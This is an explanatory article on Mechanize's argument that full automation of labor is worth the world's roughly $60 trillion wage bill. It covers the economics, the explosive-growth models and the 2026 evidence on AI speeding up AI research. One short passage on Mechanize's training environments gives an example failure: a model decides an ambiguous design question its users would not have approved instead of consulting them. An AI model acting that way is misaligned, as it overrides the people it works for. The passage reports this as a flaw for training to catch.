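# Mechanize's argument that automating all work is worth the world's wages

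## The claim and where the $60 trillion comes from

Mechanize is a company in San Francisco that builds simulated workplaces where artificial intelligence (AI) systems practise doing jobs. Three researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched it on 17 April 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy". In their announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured the potential market by what people earn from work, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

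The argument is that employers already pay this much for labor, so a technology that could supply all of that labor should be worth a sum of the same order. An economy's wage bill is the total paid to its workers in a year. Full automation means that machines can do every paid task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as people, even though employers might still keep people in some jobs for other reasons.

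### The company and its founders

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies how fast AI is improving and what it may do to the economy. Dyos (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 and that Barnett and Erdil worked there as researchers. Welcome to the Jungle, a job site, also lists Besiroglu as a former research scientist at MIT and says that he and Barnett worked earlier at the forecasting platform Metaculus. This background helps explain why a start-up selling training material for software agents introduced itself with a figure from macroeconomics.

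Mechanize's product is much narrower than its mission. The company sells reinforcement-learning environments to the leading AI labs and does not train its own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In a note for job applicants, Mechanize compares each task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent, with a prompt, room to build a complex solution, and a grader that gives the result a numerical score. One engineer takes a task from idea to submission in roughly a week, spending most of that time on the grader, which combines ordinary software tests with a written rubric that a language model applies.

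The failures the company looks for suggest what it means by automating a job. In one example, which has more to do with workplace conduct than programming, a model settles an ambiguous design question when it should have asked the people concerned, and picks something its users would not have approved. The founders' announcement lists related abilities that AI systems lacked in early 2025, such as coordinating with others, changing priorities when something goes wrong, and carrying out long plans without going off course.

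By the summer of 2026, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff of about 35 and license its technology, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, more than ten engineers had reportedly followed, and Mechanize would probably continue under a new chief executive.

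### A market and a growth forecast

The announcement makes two economic claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that the wage bill is the "market potential" of the founders' work. Start-ups define a potential market as what customers now spend on whatever a new product would replace. A maker of electric vans, for example, might cite what firms spend on diesel vans. Mechanize's work is meant to replace labor, but the company sells training environments to AI labs, which in turn sell models to the employers who pay wages. The $60 trillion is therefore the potential market for all AI labor, and training environments would be a small part of it.

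The choice of wages as the measure also depends on where AI's value is expected to come from. Barnett and colleagues expect "the lion's share of value from AI" to come from ordinary jobs, and contrast this with "geniuses in a data center", a phrase for AI that contributes mainly through scientific and technical breakthroughs. If they are right, it makes sense to count everyone's pay. Someone who expected most of the value to come from new medicines and materials would have less reason to start from total wages.

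The other claim is that completely automating labor would probably bring explosive growth, and with it higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. Explosive growth usually means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times today's pace. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, and reaches nearly fourteen times its starting level in a decade.

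Either claim could be true without the other. AI could take over a large part of today's paid work and save employers a lot of money while growth rose only modestly. If growth did become explosive, today's wage bill would soon be a poor guide to the stakes, because $60 trillion would be a small fraction of output within ten years.

### Rebuilding the world figure

Barnett and colleagues gave no source or calculation for their numbers, but a reader can come close with two statistics. One is world output. The other is the labor share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to pay for work, as opposed to going to owners of capital and land. The International Monetary Fund put world output in 2024 at roughly $110 trillion, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) put the global labor share at about 52 percent. Multiplying them gives

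wage bill = labor share × output ≈ 0.52 × $110 trillion ≈ $57 trillion.

That is within about 5 percent of the founders' figure, which is close enough for a number they gave as approximate.

The ILO's labor share includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. This matters a good deal for a world total because most working people in much of Africa and South Asia are farmers, traders or craftspeople who draw no wage, and counting only wages would miss them. Statisticians have to judge how much of a farmer's income is a return on labor and how much is a return on land and tools, so the result is less precise than its decimal places suggest.

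Epoch AI has since published a lower figure. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) put worldwide labor compensation "on the order of $50T". They were discussing simulations with *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, and their other numbers allow a rough check. They give the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 as both $25 trillion and 24 percent of world output, which implies output of about $104 trillion. Labor compensation of $50 trillion would be about 48 percent of that. The $10 trillion gap between the two estimates makes little difference to an argument about orders of magnitude. Potlogea and Ho also claim, more cautiously, that AI would capture "much of" the total under full automation.

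The choice of exchange rate makes a bigger difference than the choice of labor share. The $110 trillion figure is the sum of each country's output, converted into dollars at market exchange rates. At those rates, a rupee buys far less in Chicago than in Chennai, because rent, haircuts and most other services cost less in poor countries. Economists correct for this with purchasing-power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere. On that basis, world output in 2024 was nearly $200 trillion, and the same labor share would give a wage bill of about $100 trillion.

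The right total depends on the question. Market rates suit a company that wants to know what employers could pay it in dollars, and the founders seem to have used them. The higher figure is the better guide to how much useful work people do. A total at market rates can also change when nobody's work has changed. If the dollar rose by 10 percent against every other currency, for example, the $42 trillion earned outside the United States would shrink to about $38 trillion.

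### Rebuilding the American figure

The $18 trillion is harder to match. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts total employee compensation at roughly $15 trillion for 2024. A little over $12 trillion of this was wages and salaries, and the rest was mainly employers' payments for health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. An employer who replaced a worker would save these costs too, so they belong in the calculation.

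Most of the remaining gap comes from the self-employed. The same accounts record about $2 trillion of proprietors' income, the earnings of people who run unincorporated businesses, from plumbers to partners in law firms. Part of that is pay for their work and part is a return on their equipment and premises. Adding all of it brings the total to $17 trillion, though this overstates their pay for work.

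The last trillion may be rounding, or the founders may have calculated the figure differently. American output in 2024 was about $29 trillion, so $18 trillion is 62 percent of it. That is close to the labor share that economics textbooks have long used for the United States, which is 60 percent or a little more. So the figure is on the high side but defensible, provided that "paid" covers benefits and the earnings of the self-employed. Reading it as wages and salaries alone would overstate them by nearly half.

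The two totals show that the supposed value of automating all work is spread unevenly between the United States and the rest of the world. The United States has about 160 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, or under 5 percent, but 30 percent of the wage bill. That is about $110,000 a year per American worker, including benefits, and less than $13,000 for the average worker elsewhere.

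### What the figure takes for granted

A wage bill is a cost that employers bear today. To treat it as the value of automating all work, a reader has to accept several further things, and a small formula helps to keep them apart. Call the wage bill W, the yearly cost of having AI do the same work C, and the resulting change in output ΔY. The yearly gain to employers, at today's prices, is then

gain = W − C + ΔY.

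If output stays the same, the gain is close to $60 trillion only when W covers every worker and C is close to zero. A fall in output would reduce the gain. A large enough rise could make up for a smaller W or a higher C, but the estimate would then depend on the growth forecast as well as on wages.

The total covers every job, including those of nurses, roofers, cooks and farmhands, so automating all of them requires capable robots as well as capable software. Mechanize started with software engineering. Dyos recounts that Besiroglu told reporters "our immediate focus is indeed on white-collar work". The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers, who earn around $140,000 on average. Their combined pay is about $240 billion, a little over 1 percent of total US wages.

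White-collar work is a much larger target. A rough proxy for it is the set of jobs that people can do entirely from home. In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that these made up 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages. That share of $18 trillion is about $8 trillion. The proxy is rough because it includes many teachers, whose work involves more than a screen, and because software can't always do a job that a person can do from home. Dingel and Neiman also found that such jobs are less common in poorer countries, so probably well under half of the $60 trillion is within reach of software alone.

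The founders did not expect even that part soon. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett estimates that agents will be able to handle any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil say 20 to 30. AI has advanced quickly since then, and those estimates may already look too long. Still, money that arrives in twenty years is worth less to an investor than the same amount today, and the headline figure is not discounted for the wait.

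Besiroglu told TechCrunch that people would become "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This is also in some tension with the company's goal, because full automation in the strict sense would leave no such roles. If they do survive, the wages people earn in them must be subtracted from the $60 trillion.

**AI costs little to run.** The gain from automating a job is the worker's wage minus the cost of the chips, electricity, robots and repairs needed to do the work. Suppose an AI system could do one person's work for $20,000 a year. Replacing the average American worker would then save about $90,000, but replacing the average worker in the rest of the world would save nothing, because that worker costs less than the machine. Savings outside the United States would come only from workers in other rich countries and well-paid workers in poorer ones, so most of the $42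 trillion earned there could not be saved. The definition of full automation only requires machines to be at least as cheap as people, which allows for a saving of one dollar. For the gain to approach the whole wage bill, machines have to cost far less than the workers they replace.

The formula assumes that the replacement work is as good as the original. If a firm replaces its support staff and then loses a tenth of its customers, the lost sales offset some or all of the savings on wages. The founders would say that the formula instead understates the gain, since AI systems could work around the clock and in far greater numbers than people, which would raise output. That is a reasonable expectation, but it rests on their growth forecast, and the wage bill alone is not evidence for it.

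The $60 trillion figure assumes that AI labor would sell at today's wages, which come from a market where human labor is scarce and employers bid for it. A technology that could supply almost any quantity of labor would make labor less scarce and probably change its price. If several labs sold equally good AI workers, competition would push prices toward the cost of running them. Employers and their customers would still benefit, but the labs' revenue could be far below the $60 trillion presented as the size of the market.

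## Whether wages measure the value of automation

The value of AI labor would depend on how much extra labor adds to output. Economists call the extra output from one more worker, with everything else unchanged, the marginal product of labor. In a competitive market, it sets the wage. If one more baker earns a bakery an extra $200 a day after the cost of flour, the bakery will pay up to $200 a day to hire one, and competition from other bakeries will push wages toward that amount. Employers who face little competition, such as the only hospital in a town, can pay workers less than they add, so wages there understate the value of the work.

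The wage also reflects the value of the last worker hired, who usually adds less than the earlier ones did. With the same two ovens, a tenth baker adds less bread than the second. A standard formula, called a production function, captures this for a whole economy:

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.4

Y is output, L is labor, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The exponents are output elasticities, meaning the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent. One percent more labor therefore raises output by about 0.6 percent. The marginal product of labor is 0.6 × Y/L, and multiplying that by the number of workers gives a wage bill of 60 percent of output.

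### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that the world produces $100 trillion a year and pays $60 trillion of it in wages, the founders' figure. Suppose also that AI workers cost nothing to run and are exactly as good as people. The value of automation then depends on how many AI workers there are and what equipment they have.

| What happens | Output a year | New output | Pay per human worker |
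|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI replaces every worker one for one, and people stop working | $100 trillion | None | Nothing |
| (b) An equal AI workforce joins people, and capital stays fixed | $152 trillion | $52 trillion | Down 24% |
| (c) Total labor grows tenfold, and capital stays fixed | $398 trillion | $298 trillion | Down 60% |
| (d) Labor and capital both grow tenfold | $1,000 trillion | $900 trillion | Unchanged |

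In case (a), the economy has as much labor as before and produces as much as before, so the $60 trillion that employers save is a transfer from workers. The only gain is leisure, which most people probably value at less than their pay, since they choose to work. A company could still profit greatly from a transfer, so the wage bill may be a fair guide to the size of a market even when it is a poor measure of what society gains.

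In case (b), doubling labor multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Each worker adds less because twice as many workers share the same equipment, so the wage falls by 24 percent. People lose about $14.5 trillion in pay, while the owners of AI and capital gain about $66 trillion. Nearly $52 trillion of that gain is new output, and the rest is a transfer from people's pay.

With ten times the labor and no new equipment, as in case (c), output only quadruples and the wage falls by 60 percent. If capital grows tenfold too, each worker has as much equipment as before, so output grows tenfold and the wage returns to its old level. But the economy would first have to build that equipment, and estimating how quickly it could do so requires a growth model.

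The wage bill is a first-order estimate, which scales up the value of a small change in proportion to its size. For one percent more labor it is almost exact: the wage-based estimate is $0.6 trillion of new output, and the formula gives $0.599 trillion. Full automation is a much larger change, so the estimate can be too high or too low. In this example, $60 trillion is too high if AI only replaces people, a little too high if AI doubles the workforce, and far too low if labor grows tenfold. The founders' growth forecast is closest to case (d), so by their forecast the figure is conservative.

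### Ordinary work and research

The example treats all labor alike, but research also raises A, which makes every worker and machine more productive. Erdil and Barnett still expect more value from automating ordinary jobs, and they explain why in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all presented scientific progress as AI's main benefit.

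Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of past growth. Labor productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker), and about 0.8 percentage points came from growth in A. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research and development (R&D) at private firms with only 0.2 points. Erdil and Barnett add about another 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or roughly 20 percent of productivity growth. They attribute much of the remaining growth in A to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

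The Epoch AI essay then compares research with labor in general. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. The output elasticity of labor is about 0.6, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times that of R&D. If they instead assume that all growth in A comes from research, which favors research, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply an R&D elasticity of about 0.3. In the $100 trillion economy, doubling research at that elasticity would eventually add about $23 trillion a year, compared with $52 trillion from doubling all labor.

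These numbers are good evidence that automating ordinary work is worth more in total, but they also imply that each AI worker would add more by doing research. If research has a fifth of the effect of all labor for a twentieth of the pay, a dollar of research labor adds about four times as much output as a dollar of ordinary labor. At an elasticity of 0.3, the multiple is ten. The true multiples are lower because some of research's effect comes from laboratories and instruments. Still, while AI workers are scarce, society might gain most by putting many of them on research.

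Erdil and Barnett answer that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so companies will put AI where they can collect the revenue. This is persuasive as a forecast of what AI labs will sell, but weaker as an argument about value to society, which includes benefits that companies can't collect revenue from.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do from a US occupational survey and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The top-ranked task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, and others involved preparing tissue samples or using electron microscopes. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results. They conclude that by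 the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

Those labels were guesses by two authors and a language model, and AI has since become much better at operating software and carrying out long projects. The physical part of the argument has held up better. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. But AI can speed up research without taking over a whole job. For example, a chemist who spends half as long on analysis and writing has more time for experiments.

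### Benefits that prices miss

Critics of the essay say that spending is a bad guide to the value of research because much of the benefit spills over to others. A firm that invents a better battery can't charge everyone who learns from its design. Erdil and Barnett accept that spillovers may be large, but doubt they are large enough to rank research above labor. Productivity differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research, and even when they credit research with all productivity growth, its elasticity is only half that of labor.

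Private spending can also overstate the value of research. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gave the example of Amazon spending billions to perfect its logistics when shoppers would otherwise have been almost as well off at Walmart. Most of Amazon's reward would then be a transfer from a competitor. Trammell cited work by the economist James Bessen and a co-author suggesting that this kind of research has become more common, but Trammell wasn't sure they were right.

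Another objection is that output statistics can miss much of what new goods are worth to the people who use them. A $10 course of antibiotics that saves someone's life adds $10 to measured output, and a cure for cancer could be worth far more than its effect on measured output. Barnett replied to readers that he and Erdil were claiming that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating other labor, not ranking technological progress below other goods. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside research.

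This reply makes the claim clearer, but it still measures value by output, which is what the critics object to. Trammell imagines an economy whose only good is horses. Its measured output can grow without limit as the herd grows, yet its people never live as well as a middle-class American today. The $1,000 trillion in the worked example has the same weakness, because the formula cannot distinguish ten times as many of today's goods from new ones. In their launch announcement, the founders promised goods that nobody can yet imagine, and today's wages are a poor measure of those goods' value.

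### AI research that speeds itself up

AI research could be an exception to the historical pattern because it can produce more researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, AI systems might find more efficient algorithms. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Erdil and Barnett call this possible runaway process a "software-only singularity". They would consider it about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only thing that mattered.

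They think it is unlikely because researchers also need experiments, which use computing power. Nobody has a good estimate of how far clever ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments, so the Epoch AI essay uses a figure from manufacturing, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input eventually limits output. If the same value held for AI research, and researchers and computing power started out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers would speed up progress only about fivefold.

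Erdil and Barnett also noted that software libraries and early coding assistants had already automated part of researchers' work, with only marginal effects on the pace of science. They called all this evidence low-quality and did not rule out that AI research might be different. Critics added that labs had good reasons to automate their own research early. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, failed experiments do little harm, and the labs know this work better than any other.

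### The evidence from 2026

More direct evidence came in November 2026, when the AI evaluation group METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

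The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main measurement as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can therefore examine the measured speed-up more easily than the claim that AI caused it.

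Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress would require a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and its software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. Cotra weights these equally in a formula like the production function above, with an exponent of one half on each. Labor then has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

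If that is roughly right, Erdil and Barnett were correct that extra research labor runs into diminishing returns when computing power does not keep up. But a doubling is far more than the marginal effect they saw in earlier automation. It also came before AI had taken over a large share of ordinary jobs, whereas they expected it to come after. Computing power has not clearly become a bottleneck, either. METR saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

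By contrast, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief was crediting recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) for Gemini's recent gains, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). An executive's explanation of a product's success is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, so the October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers. The two labs may also have been moving at different speeds.

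It is also unclear how much ordinary work benefits from faster progress on well-specified tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It looks at the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. The benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents that speed up research but perform unevenly. Most paid work is closer to these messy internal projects than to a benchmark, so a doubling on benchmarks could mean a much smaller increase in the wages that AI could replace.

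Even if AI greatly sped up AI research, automating ordinary jobs could still be worth more than automating research. Faster research would lead sooner to systems that can do ordinary jobs, and Erdil and Barnett expect most of the revenue to come from those jobs. METR's estimate is therefore stronger evidence against their forecast of which work AI would transform first than against their view of which work would bring in the most revenue.

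## From full automation to explosive growth

In the worked example, the largest gain came when labor and capital both grew tenfold. Human labor can't grow like that because a worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and richer countries have tended to have fewer children. Machines are easier to multiply because a firm that earns more can buy more of them. Economists call machines an accumulable input, meaning people can increase the supply by investing output.

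AI that could do every job would make it possible to accumulate labor too. A company that wanted more engineers could buy chips and run more copies of the software. The extra engineers would raise output, and some of that output could pay for more chips. The founders therefore expect there to be far more labor than exists now, and they treat $60 trillion, the price of today's labor, as a starting point.

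Two of the founders had worked through this idea before they started the company. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments for explosive growth and weigh nine objections. They measure the 30 percent threshold from the previous peak in world output, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The first argument combines production with research:

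Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

Y is output and A is productivity, as before. K now covers every physical input that investment can increase, including AI workers, and β is the output elasticity of K. I is spending on research. One percent more of it speeds up progress by λ percent. Ideas also get harder to find, so each one percent rise in productivity slows progress by φ percent. Growth accelerates if

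λ/φ + β > 1.

The ratio λ/φ is the long-run R&D elasticity. Work by Bloom and colleagues implies a value of about 0.32 for the United States, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

Suppose an economy doubles its physical inputs and its research spending. If β is 1, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^1.32, or about 2.5, so the next doubling of inputs comes sooner than the last. If β is 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth stays steady. If β is below 0.68, growth slows.

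Today, β covers capital but not labor. With the worked example's figure of 0.4 for capital, the sum is 0.72, too low for explosive growth. Full automation adds labor's 0.6, which raises the sum to 1.32. If land and other fixed inputs accounted for a tenth of output, the sum would still be high enough, at about 1.22.

The condition shows only that growth would speed up, not that it would reach 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration could be short and stop before that point, and that the theory behind the condition is hard to test. The theory fits the long acceleration of growth in the past, when more output meant more people, and the slowdown after birth rates fell. But some economists attribute more of that acceleration to institutions, such as secure property rights.

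### A workforce that money can buy

The second argument leaves out research altogether. Technology stands still, and doubling both labor and capital only doubles output. Growth can still exceed 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough. Using American data, and an output elasticity of 0.7 for labor, Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Here c is the price of an AI system that does as much work as an average American worker, and s is the savings rate, the share of output that the economy invests.

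The price estimate starts from the human brain. In a report, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess was that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The savings rate then has to be about 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country.

The result is very sensitive to this estimate. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, which is also within Carlsmith's range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the required savings rate is 100 percent, leaving nothing for consumption. At a savings rate of 20 percent, output would grow by about 6 percent a year, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, but they answer that the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, so AI that arrived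 10 to 20 years later would be far cheaper to run.

Even $15,000 is too low, because the formula requires the price of a worker that lasts, and by the paper's own hardware figures that sum buys only about one year of computing. Buying three years' worth at the start would cost about $45,000 and raise the required savings rate to 43 percent. The formula also leaves out wear. According to a footnote, the savings rate would have to double to 40 percent if chips and machines lost 30 percent of their value each year.

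The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. The paper mentions industrial welding robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would require the economy to invest more than 80 percent of its output. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production would cut the price, but the calculation is still much stronger for office work than for the whole economy.

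### A one-time jump

The third argument doesn't need growth to stay high. If AI took over most tasks within a few years, output could jump to a new level, and growth would be explosive along the way. In this model, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Here f is the fraction of tasks that people still have to do, and ρ describes how much a shortage in one task holds back the rest. A more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the factor is 0.1^(−2), or 100.

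Half of that effect comes from AI and half from people. Unlimited AI work on 90 percent of tasks raises output tenfold. Everyone who used to do those tasks then moves to the remaining 10 percent, which raises output tenfold again. If they couldn't move, for example because an accountant can't easily become a nurse, the second tenfold gain would disappear.

"Unlimited" is also a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million brain-sized AI workers, compared with roughly 3.5 billion human workers. They regard this as the weakest of their three arguments, partly because nobody knows what value of f is realistic.

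The value of ρ is uncertain too. They take it from studies of how easily American firms swap labor for capital, which suggest a range from −1.2 to −0.14, but swapping one task for another may be harder. With ρ = −2 and a quarter of tasks left to people, output would rise only eightfold. That would still be enormous, but would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years.

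### What could prevent it

**Regulation.** Governments could limit the training of large models, or require people to supervise AI in hospitals and courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rewards for allowing AI would be huge and that rules would have to hold worldwide for decades. They point to Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that technology spreads to rivals, but weaker evidence against rules that keep people in certain jobs, since a hospital that has the technology must still obey licensing laws.

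Land and energy stay scarce however much an economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that people have built on only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even if the economy never used either more efficiently. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years. These limits could therefore make explosive growth brief without preventing it.

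The speed of construction may be a tighter limit. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in those best years, though AI would help with the building.

**Slow automation.** Robotics might take decades longer than software, and a rise in output spread over many decades need not be explosive. Even a 10,000-fold increase over 80 years averages only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They add that growth would come late, because the last tasks are the most valuable to automate.

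The formula for the one-time jump shows how late explosive growth would begin. Suppose AI takes over one percent of all the original tasks each year, and ρ is −1. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year and by 4 percent a year once half the tasks are automated. Growth passes 30 percent only when people are doing about 8 percent of the original tasks. This example is a good answer to the claim that steady automation must mean steady growth, but only if AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks.

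Some tasks may stay with people, because customers may want a human therapist or teacher and companies may not trust AI with important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would value 5 to 10 percent of tasks only when other people do them, which would still allow output to rise more than a thousandfold if bottlenecks were mild. They take unreliable AI more seriously, and think it could quite plausibly block explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and bottlenecks were tight.

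### Even odds, or "likely"

Erdil and Besiroglu say regulation, fixed resources, slow automation and unreliable AI are each "unlikely" to block explosive growth, meaning that each has a 10 to 33 percent chance of doing so. But if each had a 20 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance that none of them blocked it would be only 41 percent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the obstacles share causes. AI that was good at solving problems would probably help to overcome several at once.

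They judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", a probability of 33 to 66 percent, given near-complete automation. They warn against high confidence in either direction because no one has tested the models under conditions like these.

In the launch announcement, Barnett and colleagues were more confident, describing explosive growth as "likely to result from completely automating labor". "Likely" means 66 to 90 percent on the 2023 paper's scale. Complete automation is a stronger condition than near-complete automation, which may explain part of the difference. The word also fits the forecast Barnett gave in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a podcast with Erdil released three weeks before the launch. He was 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap AI as capable as people at everything would bring growth of 30 percent a year. But the announcement contains no argument for odds better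 than even.

### Why later models disagree

Later work has mostly studied the years before full automation. Erdil was the first author of *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, which links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do. It ranks tasks by a single measure of difficulty, so it doesn't treat plumbing differently from bookkeeping, and it uses one fixed number for how well AI and human work substitute for each other. The only research it includes is on AI hardware and software. *GATE* notes that models of this kind often predict that growth will level off after full automation, and suggests adding wider research to test that prediction. It is therefore a poor test of the first of the three arguments, which implies that growth would keep accelerating.

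The model also assumes that a single planner invests whatever is best for society. In a September 2025 episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Epoch's director, Sevilla, and its head of data, Edelman, discussed a more cautious path. Edelman expected investors to spend a multiple of what AI already earns, which would delay the boom. Both expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work by about 2035. Sevilla thought this could bring growth of about 10 percent a year. He thought 30 percent growth would need robots, because people can do only about 30 percent of American work, measured by time, entirely remotely. Edelman was less sure that robots would be such an obstacle, since AI could help design cheaper ones.

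The formula for a one-time jump gives a figure close to Sevilla's. If people keep 70 percent of tasks and ρ is −1, output roughly doubles. Spread over ten years, that adds about 7 percentage points a year to ordinary growth.

Economists at Anthropic have since modeled the US economy in more detail. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible versions of 2030 but gives no probabilities for them.

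| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | Output compared with no AI | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 32.4% higher | 15.4% |

The extreme scenario has the same share of AI tasks and the same value of ρ as Sevilla's example, but output rises by about a third instead of doubling. This is mainly because AI makes each task only a little over twice as productive, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes an unlimited supply of AI work. Displaced workers also take time to find new jobs, and the supply of capital is limited. The gain fell to 21 percent when Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to expand, and rose to 43 percent when capital was available in any quantity at a constant cost.

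Explosive growth therefore depends on AI doing physical work as well as office work, on AI labor being cheap enough to use in vast amounts, and on factories and power stations expanding almost as fast as software. If any of these conditions fails, growth could be 5 or 10 percent a year, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country. Faster research could add more. Korinek and colleagues find that it adds less than one percent to output by 2030, but they call this a lower bound because their model leaves out important ways AI research could speed up automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

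### How soon

The founders expected that automating computer-based work alone would take one to three decades. Around the time of the launch, Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that he expected it by about 2045. Besiroglu expected it slightly sooner. He reasoned that AI had gained one major ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, about every three years, with computing power growing roughly a thousandfold each time. He thought several abilities were still missing, but that computing power could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizable share of world output.

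In the March 2025 podcast, Erdil estimated that it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett estimated 10 to 15 years. Erdil put little weight on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, because few people earn a living by proving theorems, and looked instead for competence at ordinary work.

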